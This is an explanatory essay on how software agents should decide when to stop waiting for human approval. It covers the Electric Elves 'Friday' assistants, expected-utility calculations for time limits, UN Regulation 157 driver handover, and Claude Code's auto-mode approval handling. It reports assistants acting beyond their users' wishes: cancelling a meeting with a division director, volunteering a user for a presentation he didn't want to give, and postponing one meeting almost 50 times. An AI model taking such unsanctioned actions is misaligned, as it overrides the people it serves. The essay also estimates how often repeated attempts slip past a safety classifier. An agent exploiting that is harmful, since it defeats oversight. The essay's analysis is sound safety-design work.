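Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe found that a simple time limit can work very badly. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* describes Electric Elves, a system their research group at the University of Southern California used in 2000. Each member had a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. Friday often had to decide whether its user would get to a meeting on time, and could ask the user on a computer or a handheld device.

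The first version learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while the other people at the meeting sat waiting for news. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. This helped, but round-the-clock use led to some dramatic failures:

- Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from earlier examples.
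- Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One assistant postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, again after a time limit ran out.

A fixed time limit did not vary with how quickly people replied or how serious the decision was. Users took five minutes on average to answer at their computers, but an hour on a handheld device. If reply times follow an exponential distribution, as the researchers assume, 63% of replies from computers would arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of those from handheld devices.

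### Planning the whole sequence

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with transfer-of-control strategies. Each strategy is a sequence of steps in which the agent can hand a decision to a person, wait for a set time, gain more time and take the decision back. In their notation, H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes and then decides for itself. D is a step that gains time, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes.

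The agent compares strategies by their expected utility, which depends on four things:

- how good a decision each party would make;
- how likely each is to reply by a given time;
- how the harm from delay grows;
- how much time a step like postponing buys, and what it costs.

For a small meeting with the user in the office, the researchers calculated an expected utility of 14.8 for deciding alone, 41.9 for asking first and then deciding, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first had no higher expected utility than deciding alone, because the user was unlikely to reply in time.

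Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000. It monitored nearly 700 meetings and never repeated the earlier failures. This evidence is informal because the three researchers were among the users and report no side-by-side comparison of the two versions. The researchers also barred Friday from postponing any meeting a fourth time, and that rule alone would have prevented the 50 postponements.

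### When to stop waiting

The same reasoning gives a time limit for the online shop. Suppose that:

- the user takes ten minutes to reply on average, and the chance of a reply in the next minute is always about 10%;
- the user's decision would be worth 60 units more than the agent's own;
- delay does no harm at first, but the harm per minute grows steadily, to 1 unit a minute after one minute, 2 after two minutes, and so on.

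Waiting one more minute has about a 10% chance of getting the better decision, so it gains about 6 units. After t minutes, the delay does t units of harm a minute. The agent should therefore keep waiting only while

0.1 × 60 > t

and should stop after six minutes. The table compares this with other limits.

| Longest the agent will wait | Chance of a reply by then | Average gain over deciding at once |
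|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 18% | 9 |
| 6 minutes | 45% | 15 |
| 15 minutes | 78% | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 95% | −23 |
| No limit | 100% | −40 |

An agent with no limit always gets the better decision eventually, but on average the delay does 100 units of harm to gain 60.

Sometimes the agent should wait without a time limit. If the harm from delay stayed at 4 units a minute, each further minute of waiting would gain 6 units and lose 4, so the agent should keep waiting until it got an answer. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any case in which it was worth asking in the first place, the chance of a reply stays constant, and the harm from delay doesn't accelerate.

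In practice, the chance of a reply usually falls as the agent waits, because silence is evidence that nobody is there. Suppose the user is equally likely to be asleep or at their desk, where they would reply in five minutes on average. After ten minutes of silence, the chance that they are at their desk has dropped to 12%. In this case, with a steady 4 units of harm a minute, the agent should give up after about three and a half minutes.

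Postponing the harm from delay can help much more than choosing the right limit. Suppose pausing the overnight reports does 5 units of harm but keeps the shop running normally for 30 minutes, after which the harm from delay starts to grow as before. If the user takes ten minutes to reply on average, there is a 95% chance of an answer within those 30 minutes, and the average gain rises from 15 to about 53.

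The benefit of pausing depends on how quickly the user usually replies. Someone who typically takes ten hours probably won't answer during the pause, so pausing gains less than 3 units and loses 5. If the user normally replies within seconds, the agent doesn't need the extra time. Scerri and colleagues likewise found that extra time is most valuable when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high.

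### Cars that ask the driver

A car on a motorway can wait only seconds for the driver to respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without the driver's help. When the system can't handle a situation, such as roadworks, it must ask the driver to take over. It keeps driving while it waits, and may slow down but not normally stop.

Within four seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the first request. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

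This resembles the strategy H(10)A, with the time measured in seconds, except that the car gets back only the authority to stop safely. It can't treat the driver's silence as permission to continue the journey. When nobody answers, an agent could follow the same principle by pausing the reports but leaving the old files alone.

The regulation also requires the car to request a foreseeable handover, such as one at an approaching exit, early enough that it can stop before the exit if nobody answers. If a coding agent's plan for a long task ends with deleting branches, it could similarly ask while the user is still at work.

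The car must also check that somebody is able to answer. It looks for signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and needs at least two within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find two, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it asks the driver to take over. Few agents check whether their reviewer is available before they start work that will need approval, although they could easily ask.

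### Why stopping is not always safe

A stationary car in a fast lane can cause a serious crash, so the regulation requires the car to stop wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances. That may be the hard shoulder, but a car that can't reach it may have to stop in its own lane. Manufacturers may offer the system at speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre.

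The stopping place matters even more when there is no driver to take over afterwards. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems in June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Two months earlier, the engineering association SAE had pointed out in *ADS* (2026) that the draft would make manufacturers report a car that failed to reach its fallback state, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. The draft also didn't define what made a place unsafe. This problem had already occurred in San Francisco, where some Waymo cars stood at intersections while they waited for an assistant.

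Stopping partway through a task can also leave software in an unsafe state. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies, with new orders going to one and old records in the other. Before it starts, the agent needs a plan for reaching a safe state from each step, either by finishing the step or by undoing it. If it can't do either without approval, it should ask for it before the first step.

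### Runs with no user present

Programmers often run Claude Code from a script, with nobody watching. According to Anthropic's documentation, these runs normally start in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance, for example with an allow rule. The "dontAsk" setting also stops the agent from asking the user questions, so the session never waits for a reply.

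When actions are repeatedly blocked in an interactive auto mode session, Claude Code asks the user. A script can also start Claude Code in auto mode with no user present. In Anthropic's original design, repeated blocks ended such a run. According to the current documentation, Claude Code refuses the blocked action and lets the agent keep working.

The change saves the rest of the job when the blocks were false alarms, but it also gives an overeager agent more attempts at something harmful. If the classifier missed each attempt independently 17% of the time, the rate in Anthropic's small set of real cases, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time, and at least one of ten 84% of the time. The real figures are probably lower, since a classifier that blocks one attempt is likely to block a similar one. Ending the run used to limit the number of attempts, so a team that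 runs agents overnight on important systems may want to restore that limit itself.

When an agent in Claude Code's auto mode tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, the terminal shows a request for approval with a two-minute countdown. Pressing any key stops the countdown, because it shows that somebody is present. If nobody presses a key, Claude Code denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered requests, it denies further ones immediately until the user sends a new message.

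Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives more general advice. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* warns that agents can stall indefinitely if an approval step has no time limit. It recommends sending unanswered requests to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, but customers must work out what is safe. For the branches, a safe default could be to leave them alone and list them in a morning summary. For the shop, it could be to pause the overnight reports and call the engineer on duty, with the deletion as a last resort if the disk is about to fill.
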